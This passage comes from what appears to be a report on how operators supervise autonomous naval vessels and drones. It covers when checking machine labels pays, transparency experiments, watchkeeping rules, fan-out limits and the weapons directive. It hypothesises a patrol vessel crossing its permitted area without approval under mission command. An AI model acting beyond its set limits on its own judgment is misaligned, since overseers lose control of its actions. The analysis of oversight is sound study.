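Checking probably takes more effort as tasks become more complex, since a contact that makes sense only as part of a group takes longer to check than one sailing alone. *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, a study of civilian users, proposes as part of a hypothesis that people also see checking as more burdensome when a task is complex. A good display can reduce the effort. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, reports some evidence that transparency helped people judge automated plans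 for a joint helicopter and drone mission more quickly.

A simple rule shows when a check is worthwhile. Let p be the operator's believed chance that the machine is right, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss from accepting an error, and c the verification cost in the same units as L. An operator who accepts the label unchecked expects to lose (1 − p) × L. An operator who checks always pays c, and still loses L if the label is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper choice when:

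(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left side is the expected benefit of the check. The figures below are an illustration, not measurements.

| | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the machine is right (p) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance that a check finds an error (d) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Loss from accepting an error (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Expected benefit of a check | 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 | 0.10 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 |
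| Verification cost (c) | 2 | 6 |
| Does checking pay? | Yes | No |

The machine mislabels 5 of every 100 items in the simple task and 10 in the complex task, but checking is worthwhile only in the simple task. Operators who follow the rule and have accurate beliefs check every label in the simple task and miss a fifth of the errors, so 1 error per 100 labels gets through. In the complex task they check nothing, so all 10 errors get through.

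The operator's trust determines p in the rule. In the simple task, an operator who believes the machine is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 95%, estimates the benefit of checking at only 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 and stops checking. Evidence of the machine's true error rate would correct this miscalibration. In the complex task, even an operator who knows the exact error rate has no reason to check. Checking would be worthwhile only if the operator believed the machine was right less than 85% of the time.

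The rule treats each check separately, although three minutes spent on one contact are unavailable for another. It also assumes that a check never leads the operator to overturn a correct label. If checks in the simple task led operators to overturn 5% of correct labels, at a loss of 20 each time, the benefit of a check would fall by about 1. The rule also ignores what the operator learns about the machine from a check, which could justify an occasional check that the rule would exclude. Finally, it identifies which checks are worthwhile but doesn't describe how operators decide, since few would do the arithmetic on watch.

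The size of the loss, L, also matters. If accepting the label "hostile" could lead to an attack on a fishing crew, L might be 10,000. The benefit of a check in the complex task would then be 400, far above the cost of 6. If an operator has no time for that check, either the operator has too many contacts to handle or the vessel has too much authority.

### The four combinations

The chance of finding an error depends on both the display and how much of it the operator can use. Suppose a good display would reveal 80% of the machine's errors to an operator who used all of it, and a poor one would reveal 20%. The operator can use everything on the display in the simple task, but only half of it in the complex task. In the simple task, d is then 0.8 with the good display and 0.2 with the poor one, and in the complex task these values fall to 0.4 and 0.1. The other figures in the table are the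 same as in the example.

| Observability and complexity | Military task | Benefit and cost of a check | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High observability, simple task | Supervising one patrol vessel in open water, with live video and a reason for each label | 4 and 2 | Skipping useful checks after a long run of correct labels |
| Low observability, simple task | Waiting for an underwater vehicle that is searching a flat seabed for mines and is out of contact | 1 and 2 | Keeping whatever trust the operator started with, whether too high or too low |
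| High observability, complex task | Supervising eight drones over a town, each with video, reasons and confidence figures | 4 and 6 | Accepting a wrong label when the evidence against it is on the screen |
| Low observability, complex task | Directing several vessels that coordinate with each other in a crowded strait, over a jammed link | 1 and 6 | Approving errors that nobody can see, or recalling the whole group after a harmless surprise |

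The better display raises the benefit of a check by 3 in both tasks. The complex task has twice as many errors, which offsets the smaller share that the operator finds. But the better display makes checking worthwhile only in the simple task, so it changes what the operator should do only there.

Operators in the mine search and the drone mission may both accept nearly everything, but for different reasons. The mine-search operator has time to spare and too little to look at, so sonar images sent when the vehicle surfaces would help. The drone operator already has more information than they can use. Even a display that could reveal every error would raise d only to 0.5 and the benefit of checking to 5, still less than the cost. Giving each operator fewer drones or highlighting labels that conflict with the video might halve the cost to 3, which would make checking worthwhile. Adding detail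 could make matters worse, since Akash and colleagues cite research in which extra detail took people longer to process and distracted them from critical information.

In the crowded strait, a better display and a lower cost may both be necessary. If neither is possible, commanders can limit what the vessels may do without approval.

### Experiments on transparency under pressure

If this account is right, transparency should be less helpful for rejecting bad advice as a task becomes more complex, unless the display also makes the advice easier to check. Few experiments test this directly. Most relevant experiments vary transparency together with time pressure or difficulty, or compare people with different capacities for attention.

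Time pressure comes closest to varying only how hard it is to check the automation's advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure, which is evidence against relying on transparency to protect hurried operators. The result supports the account only weakly. The account predicts that transparency should help less at 12 seconds, but transparency would also fail to reduce the harm if the two effects simply added together. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which transparency also failed to offset the demands of a second task.

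Their own experiments show more clearly which decisions transparency improves. The automated adviser was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked something, such as rain on a vehicle's route, or miscalculated its effect. The fuller display showed which factors the adviser had considered, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the display with the map. The fuller display did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad in either of the two new experiments. When the researchers combined the data with those from four earlier experiments, they found that it improved accuracy, but only because people accepted more good advice. People did not reject significantly more bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the adviser.

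This is a problem for anyone who relies on displays to prevent overtrust. In the checking rule, the benefit of a check comes from the errors it catches, and these participants apparently caught few extra errors even though the evidence was on the screen.

The same experiments tested when people seek more information. In the first, 73 students could choose the fuller display for each of 50 missions, and chose it 39% of the time. On average, they rated the difficulty of the missions where they chose it at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. Mistakes on high-risk missions cost students more of their bonus. Under the checking rule, this larger L should make information more valuable, but students chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference. An earlier experiment with a similar task found that higher stakes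 led people to verify more advice and reject more of the bad advice, so the evidence on stakes is mixed. The fuller display also took one click and appeared at once, so the students' readiness to use it on hard missions is weak evidence of how operators at sea would treat checks that take more time or effort.

An operator's capacity for attention may limit the value of a display. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants received no, medium or high transparency while choosing uncrewed vehicles. Transparency made people with better attention control more accurate but did not benefit the others. A complex task might also reduce the benefit of transparency by using up an operator's attention. But the study compared people rather than tasks, and people with better attention control may also differ in other ways.

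### Trained navigators and a partial exception

The closest test with trained operators partly contradicts the account. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted the output of a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

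Transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic increased workload, reduced awareness and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on how well navigators understood the system's reasoning. On that measure, the display helped most in complex traffic, where the account would expect it to help least.

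A likely explanation is that the display did some of the navigators' work. In heavy traffic, a navigator has to work out which ships matter and which rule applies to each. A display that marks those ships can make a check more effective without requiring the navigator to examine every vessel. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, so both d and c in the rule rose. The benefit is worth the extra time if there is time to spare, but the researchers warn against applying their results to time-critical work. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's thesis, likewise reports effects on awareness and task performance but not on mental workload.

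The experiment measured understanding, workload and speed. It did not show whether the navigators would have rejected a dangerous manoeuvre, which is the outcome the checking rule concerns. Understanding the system's reasoning should help, but the uncrewed-vehicle experiments show that people can accept wrong advice even with evidence of the error in front of them.

### Fast-changing tasks and unreliable comparisons

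Transparency made no significant difference in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, where people had to recognise hostile behaviour as a situation developed. The automated aid improved their performance, but they still did worse than the aid would have done alone. When the aid was suddenly withdrawn, they showed little sign of having learned the task. The researchers suggest that transparency may be less useful in fast-changing, demanding situations than in the static tasks that most experiments use. The result fits this explanation, but the comparison is with other experiments, which also differed in their displays and participants.

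Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments have a similar weakness. Giving people reasons for the advice made them less likely to accept bad advice when the map showed hazards on one route, but not when it showed hazards on two. Complexity could explain the difference, because the extra hazards gave people more to consider. However, the two experiments had different participants, and the researchers suggest that individual differences may matter more than access to reasons once people have more information about the task.

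In other experiments, the machine's accuracy changes along with task difficulty. *Guided By AI* (2024) varied transparency and difficulty in a civilian data-analysis task. The researchers expected people to trust the system more on hard tasks, but they trusted it very slightly less. The system was also less accurate on those tasks, so lower trust may have been appropriate, although trust showed no measurable correlation with accuracy. About 71% of participants said they trusted the system's suggestions, and trust was high in all conditions.

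Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, deliberately built the same link into a ship-collision task. They defined difficulty by how closely two ships would pass if nobody acted, since a narrow miss makes it harder to judge which way to turn. They also made the automation err more often on harder problems, as imperfect automation plausibly would at sea. As a result, if people follow the advice more or less often on harder problems, the cause could be the difficulty itself or the automation's lower reliability.

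Very few of these experiments involve trained operators, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found the same shortage in studies of appropriate reliance. Of the experiments described here, only the navigator experiment varied both transparency and complexity with trained operators, but its participants were not military supervisors deciding whether to accept wrong advice.

Vogl and colleagues tested Army aviators, but all of them did the same four simultaneous tasks, so the experiment can't show whether transparency would have affected them differently with less to do. Its main finding, that transparent displays increased workload, is also less certain than its p-value alone would indicate, because some of the averages in the report point the other way. With transparent displays, the aviators had a higher average multitasking score (about 0.80, compared with 0.63 without them, where higher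 is better) and predicted future events more accurately (0.63, compared with 0.29). Their overall workload ratings were about 61 out of 100 with either display. The averages do agree with the report's conclusion that transparency reduced comprehension of the current situation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency lowered workload when people had only the uncrewed-vehicle task. The contrast between one task and four would fit the account well, but the aviators' results are too inconsistent for it to be reliable.

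Averages across many experiments don't show how observability and task complexity combine. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and others, which found that transparency generally improved performance and reliance but might increase over-reliance when the machine was wrong. The overall benefit could come from a large gain in simple tasks and none in complex ones.

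Explanations might even do harm under pressure. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that they can anchor hurried or overloaded people to the machine's view of a problem, so that they look for evidence that agrees with it. An operator who reads "slow speed, looping track" might then search the video for nets and fail to notice that there are none. This differs from the account based on checking, in which a busy operator only benefits less from the explanation. If anchoring is the stronger effect, operators doing complex tasks would accept more errors with a fuller display than with one that gives no reasons.

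### An experiment to separate the effects

A decisive experiment would give trained uncrewed-vessel operators the same classification job under all four combinations of display and task complexity. One display would show only labels, and the other would also show the evidence for each label and flag any data missing because of problems such as a blocked camera. Every watch would have the same number of contacts and the same time limit. In the simple watches, each contact would sail independently, and in the complex ones, operators would have to consider groups of contacts together.

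The classifier should be right 80% of the time in all four conditions, so that any difference in trust comes from the operators rather than from the classifier's accuracy. Operators could accept a label, reject it or take time to check it. The researchers would record those choices, whether each label was right, and a trust rating after each watch.

Before the main experiment, a separate group of operators should check every contact under each condition. The researchers could use the results to estimate d and c and predict where checking would be worthwhile. Without these predictions, anyone could explain away a result that contradicts the account by deciding afterwards that the display must have made checking easier.

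The main outcome would be the share of wrong labels that operators reject. The percentages below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Simple task, labels only | Simple task, fuller display | Complex task, labels only | Complex task, fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two effects add | 40% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Complexity limits the use of information | 40% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
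| Explanations anchor busy operators | 40% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| The display helps most in complex tasks | 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

In the top row, the fuller display adds 30 percentage points in both tasks, so there are two main effects and no interaction. In the second row, the display adds 30 points in the simple task and 10 in the complex one, so the interaction is 20 points. The researchers would also need to check how often operators rejected correct labels, because a display that made operators reject every label would score well on this table.

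An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect because it is a difference between two differences. If 40 operators each judged 10 wrong labels per condition, chance variation alone would give the 20-point estimate a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and differences between operators would widen it. At 80% accuracy, an operator would have to see 50 contacts per condition to judge 10 wrong labels, or 200 contacts across the four conditions.

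The account would be wrong if complexity made the added information less useful or checks more demanding in the preliminary group, yet the fuller display helped operators reject bad labels at least as much in the complex task as in the simple one. The estimate would have to be precise enough to rule out a meaningful loss of benefit, say 10 points, so a nonsignificant interaction in a small sample would not be enough.

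If the predicted interaction did appear, the researchers could repeat the complex watches with twice as much time. If the display's benefit recovered, that would suggest lack of time was the cause. If the benefit stayed small, the operators probably couldn't combine the information however long they had. The capacity coefficient, which estimates how efficiently a person processes added information, could help distinguish between these explanations. Fallon, Blaha and colleagues demonstrated it for transparency displays in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, but with data from one participant, so it would need testing on more people first.

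## Watchkeeping as a model for supervising autonomous systems

An operator who can't check everything needs rules, set in advance, for what the machine may do alone and when it must request help. Navies have long had such rules for people. A captain who goes to bed leaves the ship to a watch officer, who runs it within written limits and wakes the captain when events go beyond them. An uncrewed patrol vessel could operate under similar rules, although software differs from a watch officer in ways that affect how far an operator should trust it.

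### Approving actions and vetoing them

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. Cummings and colleagues describe an operator who intermittently gives a computer commands and receives feedback, while the computer runs the process in between.

An operator can supervise a machine through management by consent, in which it waits for approval before it acts, or management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. The Patriot air-defence system has both modes, and in its automatic mode operators have about 15 seconds to veto a launch.

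The difference between consent and exception matters most when the operator does nothing. Suppose the patrol vessel proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator is too busy to look at 30 of them. If the errors are evenly spread, 3 of those 30 are wrong. Under consent, none of the 30 goes ahead, so the vessel loses 27 useful actions. Under exception, all 30 go ahead, including the 3 mistakes. Consent therefore suits irreversible actions, such as firing a weapon at a boat, while exception suits routine course changes and emergencies in which a delay would do more harm than an error.

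Shore operators of civilian ships may have similar roles. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes a backup operator, who monitors the ship's information and decides whether to take over, from a passive one, who stands by until the system requests help. The passive operator depends entirely on the system to detect its own difficulties.

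### How a naval watch works

The U.S. Navy's (2012) substantially revised standard organisation and regulations govern watches on its warships. Each captain also writes orders for their own ship.

People have to qualify before they stand a watch. In one civilian assessment for navigation officers, *OICNW 2 2A*, the student reads the captain's orders on a ship or in a full simulator and compares the satellite position with one worked out from course and speed. The student also identifies the important navigation marks in sight, finds out about currents and visibility, and checks the radar and its targets.

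The *Commanding Officers Night Order Book* has separate parts for the captain's standing orders and night orders. Standing orders state the captain's policies for all circumstances, and night orders cover the hours when the captain is off the bridge. In the thesis *Commanding Officer's Standing Orders*, Navy lieutenant Turner (2006) calls standing orders critical to watchstanding.

Some orders specify when to call the captain. In Seaways' *Standing orders*, a captain lists numerical limits for visibility, how close another ship will pass, and how far ahead it will cross the bow. An officer who can't keep to the minimum distances has to call the captain. The limits differ between open and coastal water and reflect how the ship handles.

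According to the Department of Defense, the deck log kept during a watch records every important event affecting the crew or the safety of the ship, and it may be the only evidence a court has after an accident. At sea, a quartermaster keeps the log, not the officer directing the ship.

Watchstanders remain responsible until someone properly relieves them. The relieving officer reads the orders and examines the situation before taking over. Responsibility then passes at a definite moment, and the officer going off watch says, "I stand relieved." The captain stays responsible throughout. *The Commanding Officer* (2002), part of the Navy regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, calls that responsibility "absolute", with limited exceptions.

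Each part of this system has a possible equivalent on the patrol vessel.

| Part of the watch | Equivalent for the patrol vessel | What is hard to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Testers approve a software version for certain sea states and traffic, and the operator qualifies separately | Examiners can judge an officer's general seamanship, but test results may not carry over to untested conditions |
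| Standing and night orders | The operator sets the patrol area, minimum distances and actions that need approval, with extra limits for tonight's mission | "Use good judgement" has no exact translation into software |
| Calling the captain | The vessel alerts the operator when a contact will pass too close, a sensor fails or confidence drops below a limit | An officer can call because something seems odd |
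| Log | The vessel records its sensor data, labels, actions and alerts | No second person observes and records events on board |
| Relief | The operator going off watch briefs the next one on every vessel | A written summary may omit what the next operator would have asked about |

Designers of remote operations might give watch relief less attention than it deserves. A relieving officer compares one source with another and may notice something that the previous officer has overlooked for hours. Operators ashore could do the same by checking a sample of earlier labels against the saved images before they take over. If they only read a screen of green status lights, they adopt the previous operator's trust in the system without checking whether it is justified.

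### What "digital watchstanding" means

The phrase "digital watchstanding" has no settled definition. It can mean a machine that keeps a continuous watch within set limits and reports to an accountable human. It can also mean a human who watches machines through a console, a job that DVIDS, the US military's media service, compares to air traffic control. Operators on a command's watch floor track ships and missions while software gathers and condenses the data.

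A more modest version gives AI tools to an existing human watch. Defense Daily reports that the US Fourth Fleet wants such tools to help watchstanders sift the extra data from uncrewed systems.

These arrangements give the operator different jobs. When the vessel's software keeps the watch, the operator ashore resembles the captain, who can do other work or sleep as long as the alerts are dependable. An operator who keeps the watch through a console resembles the watch officer and has to keep looking. Commanders can easily confuse the two jobs by giving an operator a few alerts to respond to and then blaming that operator for missing something that triggered no alert.

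### What the vessel reports and what it handles alone

A captain's orders determine how much the captain will know and how much work the captain delegates. Similarly, an operator's orders to an autonomous patrol vessel determine observability and task complexity. If the vessel must report every contact, the operator sees a lot but has many decisions to make. If it reports only contacts it can't classify, the operator has a simpler task but never hears about contacts the vessel confidently misclassifies.

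Delegation can also postpone complexity instead of removing it. The operator's task is easy while the vessel steers among 24 contacts without help, but when the vessel signals for help, the operator suddenly has to understand all 24 contacts and what the vessel has already done about them.

The European MUNIN project, which developed a concept for uncrewed merchant ships, represented calling conditions with coloured flags. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a display that sorts 145 pieces of information about a ship into nine groups, each with its own flag. A green flag means normal. If the ship exceeds a limit and can't correct the problem, the flag turns yellow for something the operator should verify or red for something that needs immediate action. The operator can ask a supervisor for help, and the supervisor can call in a captain or an engineer.

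An operator with six ships therefore has 54 flags to watch instead of 870 pieces of information. However, a flag stays green as long as the ship measures a normal value, even if the sensor is wrong.

Operators also need to know which rule produced an alert. *Trustable AI*, by Dorton and Harper, describes an incident on an American aircraft carrier that was preparing to deploy from Virginia. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior watchstander reported a dangerous aircraft to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence. The officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations, then realised that the aircraft could not be there.

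The software had labelled the contact as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out. The junior watchstander didn't know about this setting and took the label as the software's best estimate. The display showed neither the labelling rule nor the evidence behind the label. Both ways of labelling a contact are sensible, but they call for different responses. A watchstander who can't rule out a bomber has reason to look again, but may have reason to sound the alarm if the contact is probably a bomber.

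The tactical action officer then lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section. The watchstander became afraid to make decisive calls, and the section needed nearly half the deployment to win back the officer's trust. One undocumented setting had damaged trust between people, and a questionnaire about trust in the software would not have measured that damage.

Dorton and Harper collected nine such stories from people with experience in naval intelligence, four about gaining trust in an AI tool and five about losing it. Whether people could understand the tool affected their trust in eight of the nine, including all five losses. In one story, a signals specialist trusted a tool to point out signals worth examining but not to identify them. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and here it came from knowing how the tool worked. Nine remembered events can't show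 how common each cause is, and people may recall a puzzling failure more readily than an ordinary one.

### How many vessels one operator can supervise

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work alone and how long a person needs to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting for attention:

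fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without help. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to understand and solve the vehicle's problem. The 1 stands for the vehicle the operator is dealing with now.

If each vessel can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one operator can supervise 10 / 2 + 1 = 6 vessels, provided none has to wait for help. If each vessel waits one minute for help, the operator can supervise only 10 / (2 + 1) + 1 ≈ 4.3, or about 4.

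Even without waiting, six vessels would be too many in practice, because at 2 minutes each in every 12 they would occupy the operator the whole time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit gives the operator 8.4 minutes in every 12, which again is enough for about four vessels.

Trust also affects how many vessels an operator can supervise, because operators act on how long they believe a vessel can run alone. If a vessel can run alone for 10 minutes but the operator checks it every 5, the operator can supervise only 5 / 2 + 1 = 3.5 vessels. An operator who wrongly believes that the vessel can run alone for 20 minutes will accept 20 / 2 + 1 = 11 vessels, and each may be in trouble for 10 minutes before anyone checks it.

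Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting time in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them officer trainees or serving officers. Each supervised four simulated drones that attacked air-defence sites, in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The participants were split into four groups of three. The first group saw the schedule as a table of text, and the second saw it as a graphic timeline. For the third, the software also highlighted busy periods and recommended changes. For the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds.

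Including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Even the veto system, which had taken over much of the work, had a 36% loss. Problems that the operator had not noticed caused most of the waiting time, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Vehicles spent much less time queuing behind one another. A faster way to give commands would therefore leave most of the delay in place.

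Unexpectedly, people using the software that recommended changes became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods it predicted for later and neglected existing problems. With three people per version, the comparison between versions is weak, but the loss in every version was large enough to give good reason to doubt predictions that ignore waiting.

The formula assumes that the vehicles are identical and work independently. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, suggest that an operator could supervise a coordinated swarm of underwater vehicles through occasional status reports. If the swarm needs no more attention than a single vehicle, the operator can supervise many more vehicles. But a fault in how the vehicles coordinate could affect all of them at once.

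The conditions under which a vessel must call the operator also affect how many vessels one operator can supervise. Suppose that in a four-hour watch in clutter, the patrol vessel labels 100 contacts and gets 30 wrong. Under a broad rule it reports 50 contacts, including 24 of the errors, and under a narrow rule it reports 15, including 10 of the errors. At three minutes per check, the operator spends 150 minutes per vessel under the broad rule and 45 under the narrow one. An operator who is busy for at most 70% of the watch has 168 minutes, enough for one vessel under the broad rule or three under the narrow one. However, the narrow rule leaves 20 errors per vessel unreported, compared with 6 under the broad rule.

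### The proposal for six ships per operator

MUNIN's designers proposed that one operator supervise six ships. The staffing concept allows ten minutes per ship per hour, so the fan-out formula gives 50 / 10 + 1 = 6, which leaves the operator no spare time. If each ship also waited five minutes for attention, the figure would fall to 50 / 15 + 1 ≈ 4.3. The comparison is rough, since routine monitoring is easier to postpone than a request for help.

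The project tested its display in simulators in 2014 and 2015. In the early sessions, operators faced one problem on one ship, such as another vessel that failed to give way. They coped, and the researchers did not reject their hypotheses about control and awareness. Later sessions presented alarms on two ships at once and added distractions such as radio calls. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the result of these later sessions as "inconclusive" because they had analysed only some of the data.

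Overall, they conclude more favourably that the tests gave no reason to reject the claim about six ships. But this is weak support, because the hardest test was inconclusive. The concept was also meant for merchant ships on the open ocean, with a crew or pilot taking over near port. A naval patrol in a crowded strait would allow less neglect time and require longer interactions.

Civilian practice has moved more slowly than the proposal. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the Norwegian company Massterly gained approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore, and that October to run two per operator. In February 2026 it began a trial with three, with bridge crews still on board.

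An operator supervising several ships can also attribute information about one vessel to another, a mistake that a captain with one ship can't make. Man and Persson cite research on these "carryover effects". For example, an operator who has just read that one vessel's camera is clean might rely on a label from another vessel whose lens is covered in salt.

### Boredom and late takeovers

Long, quiet watches make operators less alert, and reliable machines make such watches more common. Hansa considers boredom the greater risk for a mature autonomous ship, but expects overload when something goes wrong and the operator calls up everything at once. In the complacency experiments described earlier, people missed failures of reliable automation mainly when they had other work to do. An operator supervising several vessels may have little to do for hours and then face several problems at once.

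Naval routines can make this worse. Babick's *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* notes that destroyer crews often work six hours on and six off for weeks. MUNIN's researchers suggested that control centres around the world could take turns, so that whoever was in charge worked in daylight. This would reduce night work but add handovers, and the review of autonomous ships finds that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. A navy would also need secure centres in suitable time zones.

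Engineers and human-factors specialists disagree about how quickly an operator should be able to take over, a choice Hansa describes as six seconds or six minutes. Engineers want the time to be short so that operators can solve the machine's problems, while human-factors specialists point out that operators first have to work out what is happening.

In MUNIN's tests, the vessel alerted the operator to take over when the other ship was about 4 nautical miles away. If the ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, they will meet in 8 minutes. An operator who responds in six seconds has almost all of that time left, but one who takes six minutes has only two minutes and one nautical mile, which may be too little for a large ship to turn. MUNIN's participants had enough time, but they knew they were in an experiment and were waiting for something to happen.

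Operators need practice at least as much as alertness. MUNIN's researchers rejected their claim that operators could manoeuvre a ship precisely from shore, mainly because the operators were unfamiliar with the ship's handling and the support system had limited functions. Operators who spend their careers supervising will have few chances to gain that familiarity on the job, so qualification would have to include regular practice at manual control.

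Commanders can also set the calling distance to suit the operators on duty. If drills show that operators need four minutes to understand a situation after a quiet hour, then in the head-on example the vessel should call at least 2 miles before the point where it must turn. The vessel should also have a default action in case nobody answers, and the operator should know what that action is. Without a default, a vessel that loses its link as it calls for help would have no instructions.

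### Where the comparison with a human watch fails

Captains know a good deal about how people fail. They can expect a tired officer to miss things at four in the morning and a nervous one to call them too late for fear of looking foolish, and standing orders allow for these weaknesses. Captains have less experience with how software fails. For example, the naval vessel in the Solent apparently mistook a helicopter for a very fast ship.

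Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose each of six watch officers has a 10% chance of being fooled by a certain disguise. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all six are fooled is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If six vessels run the same classifier, also with a 10% chance of being fooled, and see much the same image, the chance that all six are fooled is close to 10%. An adversary who finds a disguise that works on one vessel can expect it to work on the rest.

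Relieving the watch works partly because the new officer brings a different history, though officers' shared training and habits can lead them to make the same mistakes. When a fresh copy of the same software takes over, it will repeat the previous copy's error. Different sensors, a second classifier trained on other data, or a human who samples the labels would come closer to relief by another officer.

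When vessels share a software fault, engineers can correct it on all of them, whereas a captain has to retrain officers one at a time. An operator who has seen a classifier fail on one vessel should therefore trust it less on every vessel until tests confirm the repair.

Accountability is harder to transfer to autonomous systems. A watch officer knows that an investigation may follow a collision, which is a personal reason to call the captain when in doubt. A machine has no such incentive, so designers have to build caution into the rules for when it alerts the captain. In MUNIN's concept, the captain ashore is legally responsible for every ship under the centre's command, just as on a conventional vessel. That gives courts someone to question, but holding the captain responsible is fair only if he or she could have known about the problem and had time to act.

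### Handlers and commanders

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) offers another model for the relationship between people and autonomous systems. It suggests that people should at first treat opaque systems somewhat like working dogs, with the human as a handler rather than a user. A handler can't read a dog's reasoning but is still responsible for where it goes and what it does. Wood argues that this model makes responsibility for autonomous systems easier to trace.

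Wood also distinguishes performance trust, which concerns a system's capability and reliability, from moral trust, which concerns its sincerity and ethics. The two can conflict. A weapon that holds fire near civilians will destroy fewer targets, so it may look less reliable even though it is more ethical. Trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that a unit fighting a conventional war would value.

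The handler model fits a soldier with one ground robot better than an operator with several vessels over the horizon. A handler learns an animal's habits by working beside it, while the operator ashore sees mostly reports. An update can also suddenly change a vessel's behaviour, so the operator's past experience with it may be misleading. Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point from which people and machines should move towards collaboration.

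In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth and colleagues base their proposal on how officers direct people. Under mission command, which many Western armed forces profess to follow, a leader states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues argue that the better-known idea of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and a human who manages every detail. They expect the human's role to move from control to command as machines become more capable.

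Mission command and a watch differ when events fall outside the orders. Suppose the patrol vessel detects a drifting lifeboat two miles beyond its permitted area. Under standing orders, it would stop at the boundary and call the operator, whereas under mission command it might go to the lifeboat without asking, because the commander would obviously have wanted that. Mission command makes the vessel more useful if the link is down, but it would also let the vessel cross the boundary for something it had mistaken for a lifeboat.

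Mission command also rests on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues conclude that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts. Watchkeeping is more cautious and easier to test, because it is easier to check whether a vessel called at the right distance than whether it understood an intention. Watchkeeping is probably the better model until tests show that a particular system can handle broader orders.

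### Navy training and the rule on weapons

The US Navy is now training people for these roles. *US Navy forms RASWDC to expedite autonomous tech integration* (Singsit, 2026) reports that on 24 September 2026 the Navy formally created a command to bring robotic and autonomous systems into the fleet. The command, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia, will train sailors and test new technology. *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) quotes the head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, as writing, "A prototype is not combat power." He argued that combat power also takes a trained sailor, a reliable system and clear command relationships.

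Meanwhile, seven companies began testing uncrewed vessel designs at sea for the Navy in the summer of 2026, according to *Prototype Warfare* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). In October, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported the first deployment of one of the Navy's drone boats.

Training people to operate these vessels is easier than training them to doubt the software at the right moments. Babick wants sailors to trust onboard AI enough to use it but to keep thinking for themselves. He also wants the AI to show its reasons and run without a link to shore, and he wants crews to be able to manage without it. In a qualification test for operators, examiners could plant wrong labels in a simulated watch, lower the classifier's accuracy halfway through, and record whether the candidate starts checking more contacts. They could then switch the classifier off and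 see whether the candidate can still do the job.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has adopted similar language, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in place of "meaningful human control".

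The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what. Such orders might allow the patrol vessel to fire on a certain type of attack boat in an area closed to other traffic. They would reflect what the commander knew when the vessel sailed. If a fishing fleet entered the area six hours later, the fleet's safety would depend on whether the vessel recognised the change and held its fire.

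## What combat and flight operations show about operator trust

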